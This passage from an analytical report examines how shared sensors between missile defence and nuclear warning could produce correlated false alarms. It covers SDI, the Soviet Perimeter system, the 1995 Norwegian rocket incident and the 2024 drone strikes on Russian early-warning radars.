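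BSTS was still at an experimental stage. Gale Brown (1987), in *Boost Surveillance and Tracking System (BSTS), Environmental Assessment*, described competing designs by Lockheed and Grumman. SDIO would choose one design and launch one test satellite on a Titan IV rocket to see whether it could detect and identify targets and whether its computers would work after exposure to radiation. This work did not commit the government to building an operational system. The midcourse satellites were further off because budget cuts had led SDIO to cancel one experiment and delay another.

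### Who would have commanded the defence

SDIO's 1987 report describes a series of command levels ending with the president and the defense secretary. It also says SDIO would seek US Space Command's help to work out how people would operate the defence, using a new simulation centre in Colorado. US Space Command had run American military space operations since 1985 and shared a commander with NORAD. In February 1988 it received the missile defence mission so that it could prepare to operate the system, although no decision had yet been made to build it.

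*Innovative Science and Technology (IST) in Support of SDI BM/C3* (Balko, Albini and colleagues, 1988), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses for SDIO, describes a more detailed arrangement. The institute was a research centre working for the Pentagon. A Strategic Defense commander would control daily operations. The president and the defense secretary would give overall direction through the National Military Command System, the network of command posts through which they would also order retaliation. A diagram in the study connects the defence's central command with the national leaders, regional commanders and the existing organisations for warning and attack assessment.

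Balko and colleagues considered NORAD the closest existing model for parts of the defence. They had heard that operators' mistakes had caused some of NORAD's worst false alarms, but also that trained staff could sense when something was wrong and quickly find the cause. They concluded that people had to oversee the defence, and that the national leaders and the defence commander had to decide whether to put it on alert and authorise it to fire. Authorisation to fire in the boost phase would normally have had to come in advance.

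If US Space Command had operated the defence under the 1988 arrangements, the general who judged whether North America was under attack would also have commanded the first weapons to respond. After the 1980 alarms, Hart and Goldwater had recommended separating those two jobs. SDI would have kept them separate only for retaliation, because Strategic Air Command (SAC) still commanded the bombers and land-based missiles.

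SAC already received data directly from the warning satellites, and would presumably have received data from BSTS if it had replaced them. It is less clear whether SAC's officers would also have seen the missile defence's assessment of the battle.

| Link between the defence and existing forces | Status in 1987–88 |
|---|---|
| One satellite informs both national leaders and the defence | Planned; only a test satellite was in preparation |
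| US Space Command operates the defence | Mission assigned before any decision to deploy |
| A Strategic Defense commander works through the National Military Command System | Proposed in the study for SDIO |
| Important parts of the defence go under automatic control only in a crisis | Suggested to Congress by SDIO's director |
| A false activation of the defence leads to an alert or launch of offensive forces | Feared by critics |

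The Eastport panel had said that warning implied no automatic response, so the fear in the last row was about how people and procedures might respond. SDI's planners had good reason to concentrate on real attacks. Balko and colleagues, for example, left out strategic warning and assumed that the defence had detected actual launches.

### False tracks on two screens

If sunlight on clouds had led BSTS to report five launches, as it led Soviet satellites to do in 1983, NORAD's display and the defence's display would both have shown five missiles. Comparing them would not have helped officers tell whether the launches were real, because both displays used data from the same satellite. In June 1980, officers had been able to compare NORAD's faulty messages with data straight from the sensors, but that check catches only errors that arise after the data leave the satellite.

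Reports from two satellites might not have been independent. A passive infrared sensor measures the direction of a heat source but not its distance, so a computer needs data from at least two sensors to calculate where an object is. A single track on the screen might therefore have combined data from both satellites. An officer who treated the track as one piece of evidence and the satellites' agreement as another would have counted the same observations twice.

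Some tracks would briefly have been based on prediction. According to OTA, when a bus released a warhead, the computers would first give the warhead the bus's projected path, then correct it once an infrared sensor had found the warhead. This is a sensible way to avoid losing a target, but a display that counted predicted and observed objects together could make an attack look larger than the sensors had established. The display would therefore have had to count them separately.

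### When the defence fires

Officers might also have taken the defence's own actions as evidence of an attack. If a false report from BSTS had caused the computers to launch interceptors, reports of the launches would have reached the command posts, and other American sensors might have detected the interceptors' engines. This would have looked like a battle. But the computers would have fired because the data met the conditions in their software, so the launches would have given the officers no evidence of an attack beyond the data they already had.

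With the earlier base-rate figures for calm times, an officer who mistook the defence's firing for a second, independent alarm would put the chance of a real attack at 49 per cent instead of the correct 0.1 per cent.

Even if no officer reasoned this way, procedures could have made matters worse, as they did in June 1980, when a conference about a warning already judged false led to a command plane taking off. The activation of a missile defence would surely have justified a conference at least as serious. SAC's crews might have started their engines, and missile crews might have gone on higher alert, because the defence system had reacted to sunlight. Some computer scientists who criticised SDI thought this connection with the other strategic forces was more dangerous than the interceptors.

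Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, SDIO's director, suggested to Congress that important parts of the system should go under automatic control only during a crisis. This would have prevented most accidental activations, because crises are rare. If governments spent 1 per cent of the time in crises, the rule would have cut accidental activations a hundredfold, other things being equal. But the remaining accidents would have happened when officers were most ready to believe in an attack and Soviet forces were most likely to be on alert. Whether the rule reduced the overall danger would therefore have depended on how much more harm an activation did in a crisis. The rule would still have been worse than no automatic control unless the defence's benefits in a real attack outweighed the remaining risk.

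### Lost satellites

OTA noted that a Soviet attack on the defence's satellites might begin before any ICBMs were launched. The loss of a satellite could therefore be the first sign of a nuclear war, but it could also be a breakdown. The Eastport panel cited how far to prepare for attacks on the defence as an example of a question beyond its expertise.

Satellites in a large constellation would have failed often. If 300 satellites lasted five years on average, about 60 would fail each year, or more than one a week. Two unrelated failures would fall in the same half-hour about once every ten years. The loss of one satellite would therefore be very weak evidence of an attack, but several losses close together would be stronger evidence unless a solar storm, a bad software update or another shared cause had disabled them all.

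The defence would have needed to recover from a failure before anyone had diagnosed it. OTA expected each component to monitor itself and try to recover automatically, whether a software error or a nearby nuclear explosion had caused the damage. Computers can redirect messages around a failed satellite whatever the cause of the failure, but a president deciding whether a war has begun needs to know that cause. Separate sensors that detect nuclear explosions could have helped identify it, though they would have revealed little about an attack by collision or laser.

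Sharing satellites would also have made the purpose of a Soviet attack on them harder to determine. Soviet commanders might have attacked BSTS only to stop SDI from guiding interceptors, but they would also have been attacking the American president's means of detecting ICBMs. Officers in Washington would have had to consider that the Soviet Union was blinding them before a nuclear strike. Even an accidental failure would have deprived them of evidence when they needed it to judge whether a strike was coming.

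### Shared software and clocks

A fault could also have reached both the defence and the warning system through their computers. Balko and colleagues wrote that designers preferred "implicit coordination", which let satellites act together without exchanging many messages. Each computer would have the same information and use the same rules, so all of them should reach the same decision. If the shared information included a false report of a launch, or the shared rules classified a space rocket as a missile, every computer would have made the same mistake, and their agreement could have looked like confirmation.

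SDIO could also have spread such a fault during ordinary maintenance. OTA listed sending new software versions to the battle managers as a routine peacetime task. NORAD's 1979 alarm, which began while technicians were testing software, showed that routine work can introduce errors into a live system.

The civilian systems that Balko and colleagues examined gave some evidence of how duplicated equipment fails. Every system at NASA's mission control had a back-up, and according to a presentation in the study, a system and its back-up had failed together only once, because of a software fault. The space shuttle carried a separate back-up program, which the crew could select by hand, to guard against such shared errors. But interference on the wiring that carried data to all the computers could still disrupt them all.

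Small timing errors could have made the computers count one object as two. The computers would have matched tracks from different satellites by comparing where each had seen an object at a given moment. A warhead travels about 7 kilometres a second, so if one satellite's clock was a second slow, its track would be about 7 kilometres away from the other satellite's track of the same warhead. The computers might then have listed two warheads instead of one, or two rockets instead of a single harmless one. If the defence and the warning centre had used the same faulty clock signal, both would have got the same wrong count.

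### How the Soviet Union might have reacted

Soviet officers would have watched for American preparations, including those of the defence. Some, such as a satellite warming up its weapons, would have been hard to notice. Others would have looked much like an attack. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization was studying ground-launched interceptors and rockets that would carry sensors high above the atmosphere, and was considering weapons that would "pop up" into space only when needed. An infrared satellite would at first have detected any of these as a hot plume rising from the United States or the ocean, much like the plume of a ballistic missile.

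If the defence launched such rockets in response to a false alarm, Soviet warning computers might have reported real launches, and Soviet forces might then have gone on alert. American officers would have seen the alert and raised their estimate of the chance of an attack, even though their own system had caused it. Some increase would be fair, because a frightened opponent is more dangerous, but the Soviet alert would not have shown that the original alarm was true.

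Some of the research concerned weapons that would have used a nuclear explosion to power a beam. Firing one would have required a nuclear release, as firing Safeguard's interceptors did. Firing one by mistake would have caused a nuclear explosion in space, which would have been far harder to explain to Moscow than the loss of some interceptors.

### When two alarms have one cause

Most of these problems reduce the value of a second warning. In the base-rate example, each of two sensors gives a false alarm in one half-hour in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both do so in the same half-hour only once in a million. Now let c be the share of each sensor's false alarms whose cause also triggers the other sensor, and f the false-alarm rate of each. The rate of false double alarms is then

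J = cf + ((1 − c)f)²

where the first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. If c is 5 per cent, shared causes produce 50 false double alarms in a million half-hours and coincidences produce 0.9, so J is about 51 in a million. The chance that a double alarm is real falls from about 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False double alarms per million half-hours | Average time between them | Chance a double alarm is real, calm times | Chance a double alarm is real, crisis |
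|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 57 years | 49% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 29 years | 33% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 11 | 5 years | 8% | 99% |
| 5% | 51 | 13 months | 2% | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 3 weeks | 0.1% | 50% |

If just one false alarm in a thousand has a shared cause, there are twice as many false double alarms as with independent sensors. If 5 per cent do, nearly all false double alarms come from shared causes, and making chance coincidences rarer would hardly help.

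In the last column, a double alarm in a crisis remains 95 per cent likely to be true even with a 5 per cent common cause, but only if the danger of attack has risen to one in a thousand per half-hour and nothing else has changed. A crisis could also raise the false-alarm rate to one in a hundred and the shared portion to a fifth, for instance because commanders had activated more of the defence and more computers were exchanging data. The chance that a double alarm was real would then be 32 per cent.

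Engineers could not have measured c, the common-cause share, before deployment, and operating experience would have revealed it slowly. If c had been 5 per cent, the sensors would have produced nearly one false double alarm a year, so five years without one would have been good evidence that c was smaller. If c had been 1 per cent, there would have been a 38 per cent chance of five years without one. Officers could therefore have trusted the agreement of two sensors for years before discovering a fault that both shared.

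### The case that SDI would have made the decision safer

The dangers of sharing have to be weighed against the benefits of better sensors. SDI should also be compared with the warning system that already existed, in which infrared satellites and radars shared NORAD's computers and so could fail from a common cause.

When common causes dominate, J is roughly c times f, so a new system would produce fewer false double alarms than the old one if its own c times f was smaller. Suppose the old sensors had a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, with 5 per cent of false alarms due to a common cause, and SDI's sensors cut the rate to one in ten thousand. If the common-cause share stayed at 5 per cent, the chance that a double alarm in calm times was real would rise from 2 per cent to 16 per cent. The new sensors would produce fewer false double alarms as long as less than half of their false alarms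 had a common cause. But if the old sensors had been completely independent, new sensors with a 5 per cent common-cause share would have had to cut the false-alarm rate fiftyfold to do as well.

SDI could also have helped officers dismiss a false alarm quickly. Its midcourse satellites would have looked for the bus and the warheads in the minutes between engine burnout and the first radar detection. If the alarm came from sunlight on a cloud, there would have been no bus or warheads to find. Working satellites that found nothing would therefore have given officers strong evidence of an error several minutes before the radars could. This would have required the satellites to search independently and to report explicitly when they found nothing at a predicted position.

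The Eastport panel's claim that SDI would provide more time was stronger for some sensors than for others. The panel compared high-orbit satellites with ground-based warning systems, but the Defense Support Program's satellites already detected missiles well before the radars did, so BSTS could have advanced the first warning only slightly. Confirming that warning earlier could have saved much more time. A space-based radar, for which SDIO had nearly finished the initial concepts, would have worked on a different physical principle from an infrared satellite and could have observed missiles during or soon after the boost phase.

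If such a radar had confirmed an attack at minute 5, the president would still have had to decide by minute 20 to get the ICBMs out of their silos. The briefing ends at minute 10 in Blair's timeline, which would have left ten minutes to deliberate with confirmed evidence, compared with four in the original example. But the space-based radar existed only as a concept, and BSTS, the satellite closest to launch, would have added the least time.

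A defence would also have given the president an alternative to retaliation. If sensors reported five missiles, the president could have relied on the interceptors and waited to see whether anything landed. An attack that small would probably be an accident or an unauthorised launch, and retaliating could turn it into a general war. A working defence would have been most helpful in such cases, because it would have needed few interceptors and most American forces would have survived even if it failed.

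Against a large attack, a defence could reduce the pressure to launch early by protecting the silos. Suppose the Soviet Union aimed two warheads at each silo and each had a 70 per cent chance of destroying it. Without a defence, 9 per cent of the silos would survive (0.3²). If the defence stopped half the warheads at random, each warhead's chance of destroying its silo would fall to 35 per cent, and 42 per cent of the silos would survive (0.65²). A president who knew that 420 out of 1,000 missiles would survive, in addition to the submarines, would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

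The same defence would have protected command posts less well, because there were so few that the Soviet Union could aim more warheads at each. With six warheads aimed at each post and half the warheads stopped at random, only 8 per cent of the posts would survive (0.65⁶). Planners could have given command posts priority, at the expense of silos or cities. This would have been a good use of a limited defence, since the fear of losing the ability to give orders was one of the strongest reasons for launching on warning. However, the defence would have had to work the first time, and a president who doubted that it would work would still have felt pressure to launch.

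The Eastport panel did not expect early deployments to be nearly perfect, but thought they would strengthen deterrence mainly by making it harder for Soviet planners to predict the result of an attack. That argument seems sound, because a planner who cannot tell which silos will survive has less reason to attack them. But American leaders also could not have known how many of their missiles the defence would save.

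### Soviet fears of a first strike

The reasons an American president would have been more willing to wait all depended on the Soviet Union striking first. Soviet leaders also had to consider the opposite case, in which the United States attacked their missiles first and used its defence to stop the few that survived. Reagan acknowledged in the speech announcing SDI that people could see defences paired with offensive forces as fostering an aggressive policy. Four days later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union.

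Suppose the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads, an American first strike could destroy 7,000 of them, and the defence could stop at most 3,000. These invented numbers give the following results.

| Soviet warheads that reach the United States | No American defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces launch before the American warheads land | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Soviet forces ride out the attack, then retaliate | 3,000 | 0 |

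Without the defence, a Soviet government could take time to check its warnings, because even after waiting it could still send 3,000 warheads, far more than it needed to destroy the United States as a functioning country. With the defence, waiting might leave it unable to retaliate at all. The defence would work poorly against a full Soviet attack but very well against what remained of the Soviet force, so it would give Soviet commanders a stronger reason to launch on warning.

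American officials could have answered that they had no intention of striking first and that nobody would trust an untested defence to stop 3,000 warheads. But Soviet planners would also have had reason to be cautious, and might have assumed that the defence worked better than its designers expected, just as American planners worried about the most capable Soviet attack. Doubts about the software made SDI unattractive as a shield, but they would not necessarily have reassured Moscow.

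The technology could have deepened these fears because it might have threatened Soviet command posts and warning satellites as well as warheads. Some of the lasers that SDIO was studying could have reached down to the cloud tops, and its report suggests that they might have worked against aircraft and cruise missiles. A Soviet general could have concluded that they would also work against airborne command posts. Interceptors built to hit a rising missile could probably also have hit satellites in predictable orbits, including the Soviet warning satellites.

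One likely Soviet response to SDI, moving missile launchers closer together, would have made the problem worse. The Eastport panel pointed out that concentrating missiles in one place worked best against a space-based defence, because few of the weapon satellites could reach that place at any one time. Missiles were safest from an offensive attack when dispersed, so grouping launchers to get past SDI would have made them easier for American missiles to destroy and given Soviet commanders another reason to fire them early.

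The balance between these effects would have depended on the rest of the two arsenals. If enough Soviet submarines and mobile missiles could survive a first strike, Moscow could wait, and the main effect of SDI might have been to protect American silos and give the president more time. The Soviet fear would have dominated if American missiles were accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force and the defence was good enough to stop the rest. In the example, if a first strike could destroy only 2,000 warheads, 8,000 would survive and 5,000 would get past the defence, so Moscow could wait with much more confidence.

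The Eastport panel expected offensive forces to shrink as the defence grew, but the order of these changes would have mattered a great deal. If the United States had first given up the accurate missiles that threatened Soviet silos, the defence would have looked less like part of a first strike. If it had built the defence first and kept those missiles, American leaders would have felt safer waiting and Soviet leaders would have felt less safe, perhaps for many years. During that time, a false Soviet alarm could have led to an attack on the United States however good the American sensors were.

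BSTS eventually left the SDI programme, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a history from the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center. In November 1994, the Pentagon approved a plan for the Space-Based Infrared System, which again assigned missile warning and missile defence to the same group of satellites.

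## The Soviet Perimeter system and the spread of dual-use warning sensors

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, could launch Soviet missiles after the country's leaders were dead. It entered service in 1985, according to Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article based on interviews with former Soviet officials. Thompson places it among Soviet reactions to President Reagan, including the fear that SDI would intercept any missiles that survived an American first strike. But SDI cannot have been the original reason for building Perimeter. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, dates the design to the 1970s, and the chronology in Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* has engineers finishing the command rocket by March 1982, a year before Reagan announced SDI.

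### How Perimeter would have passed on a launch order

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), the leadership first had to send a "preliminary command" that opened the communication channels. After a confirmed warning, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call, probably with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from briefcase terminals called Cheget. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to order a launch. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks they might not have retaliated against a single explosion, which they could have taken for an accident.

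An attack on Moscow could have killed all of these people before they sent the second command. The preliminary command therefore also authorised at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order under certain conditions. The main public accounts largely agree on the conditions but differ on who or what would then have issued the order.

| Step | Blair | Thompson | Podvig |
|---|---|---|---|
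| Activation | The General Staff sends a message containing part of the unlock codes | A high official switches the system on in a crisis | The leadership sends the preliminary command |
| Sign of an attack | Devices detect nuclear explosions nearby | Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors indicate an explosion | The reserve post confirms nuclear explosions |
| Sign that the leaders are gone | Contact with the General Staff breaks off | The line to the General Staff's war room goes dead | The post establishes the loss of the leadership and the General Staff's command post |
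| Launch order | The apparatus composes and sends it; a small team carries out mechanical procedures | Whoever is on duty in the bunker may send it | Someone in the chain of command assesses the situation first |

In Thompson's account, if the sensors had registered an explosion but the line to the General Staff still worked, the system would wait, probably for 15 minutes to an hour. If there were no further signs of attack, it would then shut down, because officials who could give the order were presumably still alive.

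According to Blair, a buried radio antenna would have sent the launch order to rocket sites up to 600 miles away, where command rockets would record it and launch themselves. During a flight of about 30 minutes over the missile fields, they would send firing signals directly to the ICBMs. On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union tested the sequence with a command rocket from Kapustin Yar, which relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan that then flew to a test range in Kamchatka. Military Review also reports that an SS-18 landed in Kamchatka, but it names a different type of command rocket.

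The command rockets could bypass the missile crews, who would then have had no chance to question a mistaken order. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, though not to fire. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while officers at the others recognised the error.

### How automatic it was, and whether it still exists

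Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and described everything except the small team's procedures as totally automated. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build it, however, told Thompson that the high command had rejected several fully automatic designs before 1985, and that the people in Perimeter's bunker could launch but did not have to.

Podvig's evidence supports Yarynich's account. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode. They would have switched it on in a "threatening period" and warned the enemy that they had done so. The idea did not get enough support from the leaders, and the system never operated that way. Podvig adds that no outsider knows how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had.

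A crew with the right to refuse might still have launched almost automatically. They would have been underground with a checklist to follow, and their sensors and silent telephone lines would have indicated that their country had just been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

Perimeter's current condition is uncertain. According to Military Review's chronology, a modernised version left combat duty in June 1995, which could mean it was retired or replaced. Thompson wrote in 2009 that the system was still armed, though he described it as on lower alert in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin called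 for continued upgrades to nuclear command and control, but his quoted remarks were about those systems in general.

### Whether guaranteed retaliation lets leaders wait

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet side. After the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. A leader facing an ambiguous warning could turn on Perimeter and wait, because retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed. Explosions on Soviet soil would be much easier to confirm than distant launches.

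This argument addresses the fear of decapitation, which also made launch on warning attractive to Americans. It may explain why the Soviet military kept Perimeter secret, even from its own arms negotiators. Perimeter could deter an attack only if the enemy knew about it, but it could calm Soviet leaders as long as they knew about it.

Podvig's research suggests that Perimeter helped make it possible for Soviet leaders to wait for detonations before retaliating, but that they had chosen to wait before the system existed. The Soviet Union had already rejected launch on warning as its main option in the late 1960s. It had no radars far beyond its borders, and its leaders expected enough missiles to survive an attack. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the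 early 1980s the military began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, but the procedure still required detonations before a launch.

The danger was a false trigger. RAND lists a mistaken indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. The benefit and the risk can be compared. Let L be the chance that leaders launch on a false alarm during a crisis if they have no Perimeter, M the chance that they do so if they have it, and q the chance that Perimeter itself causes a mistaken launch. Perimeter makes the crisis safer only if

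q < L − M

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 1 per cent, M is 0.2 per cent and the risk of a false trigger is 0.1 per cent for each day the system is on. Then q must be below 0.8 per cent. Switching the system on for an hour is clearly worthwhile, but after about eight days the added risk cancels the benefit, and the Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. An argument for switching Perimeter on while checking one ambiguous radar report therefore does not justify leaving it on throughout a crisis.

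The conditions could also be met without a deliberate attack. A major earthquake could meet some of them by shaking seismic sensors and cutting communication lines, though it would not produce radiation. A single nuclear warhead that hit Moscow by accident could meet all of them, even if every sensor worked. The leaders who might have decided against retaliation would then be dead, and a crew with no way to ask whether the attack was intended would have to make the decision.

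### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

Russia inherited much of this command system, and President Boris Yeltsin claimed to have used part of it in earnest in 1995. On 25 January that year, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site and rose to about 1,500 kilometres. An early-warning radar on Russia's Kola peninsula detected it and, by all indications, the warning system raised an alarm.

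Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The Nuclear Museum attributes this to a probable bureaucratic error. According to a Russian newspaper, the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather. Russian officers had reason to take even a lone missile seriously, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind their radars before a larger attack.

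The next day Yeltsin said he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time, and had followed the rocket's path with the defence minister and his generals. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects Russian and Western accounts that differ sharply on the danger. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, while Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger at all. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that three leaders received their briefcases and that Russia's strategic forces went on high alert. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, also believed the alarm had activated Yeltsin's briefcase, but wrote that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews.

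Podvig doubts that Yeltsin's terminal was active that day. No disinterested person with knowledge of the system has confirmed that it was, and he cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day later. That evidence is thin, since his source is a 2014 message from Bruce Blair. But Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate. The Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was going badly.

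Even if Yeltsin's story is true, under Podvig's account of the procedure the leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command, and there is no claim in any account of the incident that they did. An active briefcase would therefore show that the false alarm reached the leaders, but it would be weak evidence of how close Russia came to launching.

### American missile defence after SDI

By 1995 the United States had given up trying to build defences that could stop a full Russian attack. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to defending against up to 200 warheads from an accidental, unauthorised or limited launch. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI Organization the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles.

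In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty that limited missile defences. From 2004 his administration placed non-nuclear interceptors in silos in Alaska and California, and by the end of 2017 there were 44 of them. If crews fired four at each warhead, they could engage 11 warheads.

These interceptors attack warheads in midcourse, which gives soldiers time to look at the tracks and approve an engagement. SDI would have had to fire almost automatically to hit missiles during their boost phase.

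The Command and Control, Battle Management and Communications system (C2BMC) connects much of this defence. It combines tracks from satellites and radars, shows commanders in different regions the same picture, and manages radars stationed abroad. The long-range interceptors have their own fire-control system, which can use data that C2BMC relays.

Regional commanders depend on the warning satellites too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Defense Support Program's satellites detected Iraqi Scud missiles, and American crews passed warnings to troops and Patriot missile batteries. In January 2020, infrared satellites warned American troops in Iraq of an Iranian missile attack. The same sensors therefore support nuclear warning, defence of the United States and conventional fighting overseas.

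| Data path or command | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Shared by nuclear warning, missile defence and regional commanders |
| Large early-warning radars | Shared: several both warn NORAD and track targets for the interceptors |
| NORAD and US Northern Command | One general leads both, so the officer who assesses an attack on North America also leads the command that would fire the interceptors |
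| Interceptor fire control | Separate from the controls for nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear launch orders | Separate: the president's release decision leads to an emergency action message |
| C2BMC's combined tracks | It is unclear how much they influence the assessment of a nuclear attack |

A false satellite report could thus reach both missile defence crews and the officers advising the president. Nothing public suggests that firing an interceptor would automatically alert or launch nuclear forces. The general's two roles combine the jobs that Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep apart, although a separate command, STRATCOM, directs the nuclear forces.

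### Acton's argument about entanglement

As with SDI's satellites, an enemy that attacked these sensors to help its own missiles get through would also damage the American system for detecting a nuclear attack. It could now have reason to do so in a conventional war. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten such dual-use systems, even in space or far from the fighting. He fears that entanglement, the use of the same sensors, links or bases for both nuclear and non-nuclear missions, could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one that neither side intended.

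*Escalation through Entanglement* identifies three ways this could happen. The first is crisis instability, in which a government losing its sensors and communications fears that it will soon be unable to retaliate, so it fires its weapons or loosens control over them while it still can. The second is "misinterpreted warning", in which a government mistakes an attack meant to help the enemy's conventional forces for preparation for a nuclear strike. The third is the "damage-limitation window", which affects a government that hopes to reduce the harm of a nuclear war by shooting down missiles or destroying enemy launchers. If it is losing the sensors it needs to do this, it may act while it still can.

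Evidence suggests that potential enemies plan to attack such systems. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) judges that China almost certainly plans to attack satellites in a war with the United States. It adds that China is probably developing jammers against several kinds of military satellite communications, including those on extremely high frequencies, which American satellites use to carry nuclear orders. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* argues that limited or reversible cyber and space attacks could look especially attractive early in a crisis, because they would bring a military advantage and be hard for outsiders to see.

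One reply is that officers would expect these attacks in a conventional war and would not take them as a sign of nuclear intentions. The more useful a warning satellite is in a conventional war, the weaker the evidence its loss should provide of a coming nuclear attack. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons. An enemy planning to use them would destroy a warning satellite 90 per cent of the time, and an enemy without such plans would do so 30 per cent of the time. Losing a satellite then raises the chance of nuclear use to only 3 per cent. If an enemy without nuclear plans would destroy the satellite just 1 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 48 per cent.

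That reply weakens Acton's case for misinterpreted warning, but it weakens his other two mechanisms much less, because the satellite would be lost even if the president correctly understood why the enemy had destroyed it. The reply also assumes that officers know how important the satellite is to the conventional fighting and will think clearly under attack.

Using the same satellites for nuclear and conventional missions could discourage attacks on them. An enemy willing to destroy a purely conventional satellite may spare one that also provides nuclear warning, for fear of starting a nuclear war. But a commander who expects the satellite to help stop their side's missile attack the next day may decide that the risk is worth taking.

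Separating the systems would reduce all three dangers, but governments would have to buy and protect two sets of sensors. Governments have mixed nuclear and conventional systems for reasons other than confusing an enemy. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) found varied reasons for doing so during the Cold War. Extra satellites and radars could help even without full separation, because losing one sensor would matter less.

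### The strikes on Russian early-warning radars in 2024

Ukrainian drones struck the radar station at Armavir in southern Russia on 23 May 2024, according to RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station* (2024), or on 22 May, according to Kimball. The station has two Voronezh-DM radars with a range of about 6,000 kilometres. Satellite images showed debris around one of the two radar buildings, according to The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal*. The War Zone thought it was the first attack of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defences.

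A few days later, drones attacked another warning radar, near Orsk, which the Ukrainian defence columnist Zgurets estimated was about 1,700 kilometres from the front. The available satellite images were too coarse to show whether the attack had damaged the radar.

In Bloomberg News' *Ukraine Says It Struck Anti-Missile Defense Radar in Russia* (2024), a person in Ukrainian intelligence called the Armavir radar a tactical military target. The War Zone suggested that Ukraine might have attacked the radar because it could track the American ATACMS ballistic missiles Ukraine was firing. Podvig questioned how useful the radar was for this. In a post reproduced in Charter 97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear 'Shield'*, he calculated that it could not detect targets below an altitude of about 20 kilometres over Crimea, and said it might not be connected to the air defences there.

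The curvature of the Earth explains most of that limit. At a distance d, a radar beam travelling horizontally from ground level is at a height of about

h = d²/2R

where R is the Earth's radius. With d at 500 kilometres and R at 6,371 kilometres, h is just under 20 kilometres. Drones and cruise missiles would pass below the beam. A ballistic missile might rise above it for part of its flight, but the radar would help defend Crimea only if somebody passed its data to the air-defence crews in time.

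Ukraine may therefore have considered the radar dual-use when it had little conventional value. Losing radar coverage could matter to Moscow even if nobody mistook Ukraine's purpose. In the earlier example of a crisis, a satellite alarm had a 50 per cent chance of being true, which fell to 1 per cent if a working radar found nothing. A destroyed radar can't provide that check, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. Other radars might cover part of the gap.

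Kimball reports that an unnamed American official worried about the attacks' effect on strategic stability. The attacks came while the Biden administration was considering whether to let Ukraine use American weapons inside Russia. It later allowed Ukraine to fire those weapons at Russian forces attacking from across the border.

Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine listed attacks on critical sites as a possible reason to use nuclear weapons if losing those sites would undermine a nuclear response. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after the strikes, so damage to a warning radar does not automatically lead to nuclear war, even when a published doctrine appears to cover it.

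The case is still a weak test of Acton's theory. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders could mistake the strikes for preparation for a nuclear attack only if they thought the United States was behind them and about to strike. The drones also hit only a small part of the Russian warning system. An American attack on several Russian radars and satellites during a direct war would be much more alarming.

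Russia's doctrine already mentioned nuclear use after reliable data on a ballistic missile launch. In November 2024 Russia extended it to cover a massive launch of "air and space attack means". No good evidence shows that the radar strikes caused the change. Podvig reads the new text as clearly allowing launch on warning, but he thinks Russia may have published it partly to make an attacker less certain of the response. The reasons that led the Soviet Union to wait for explosions still apply, and he thinks the basic procedure is probably unchanged.

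### China's warning satellites and early warning counterstrike

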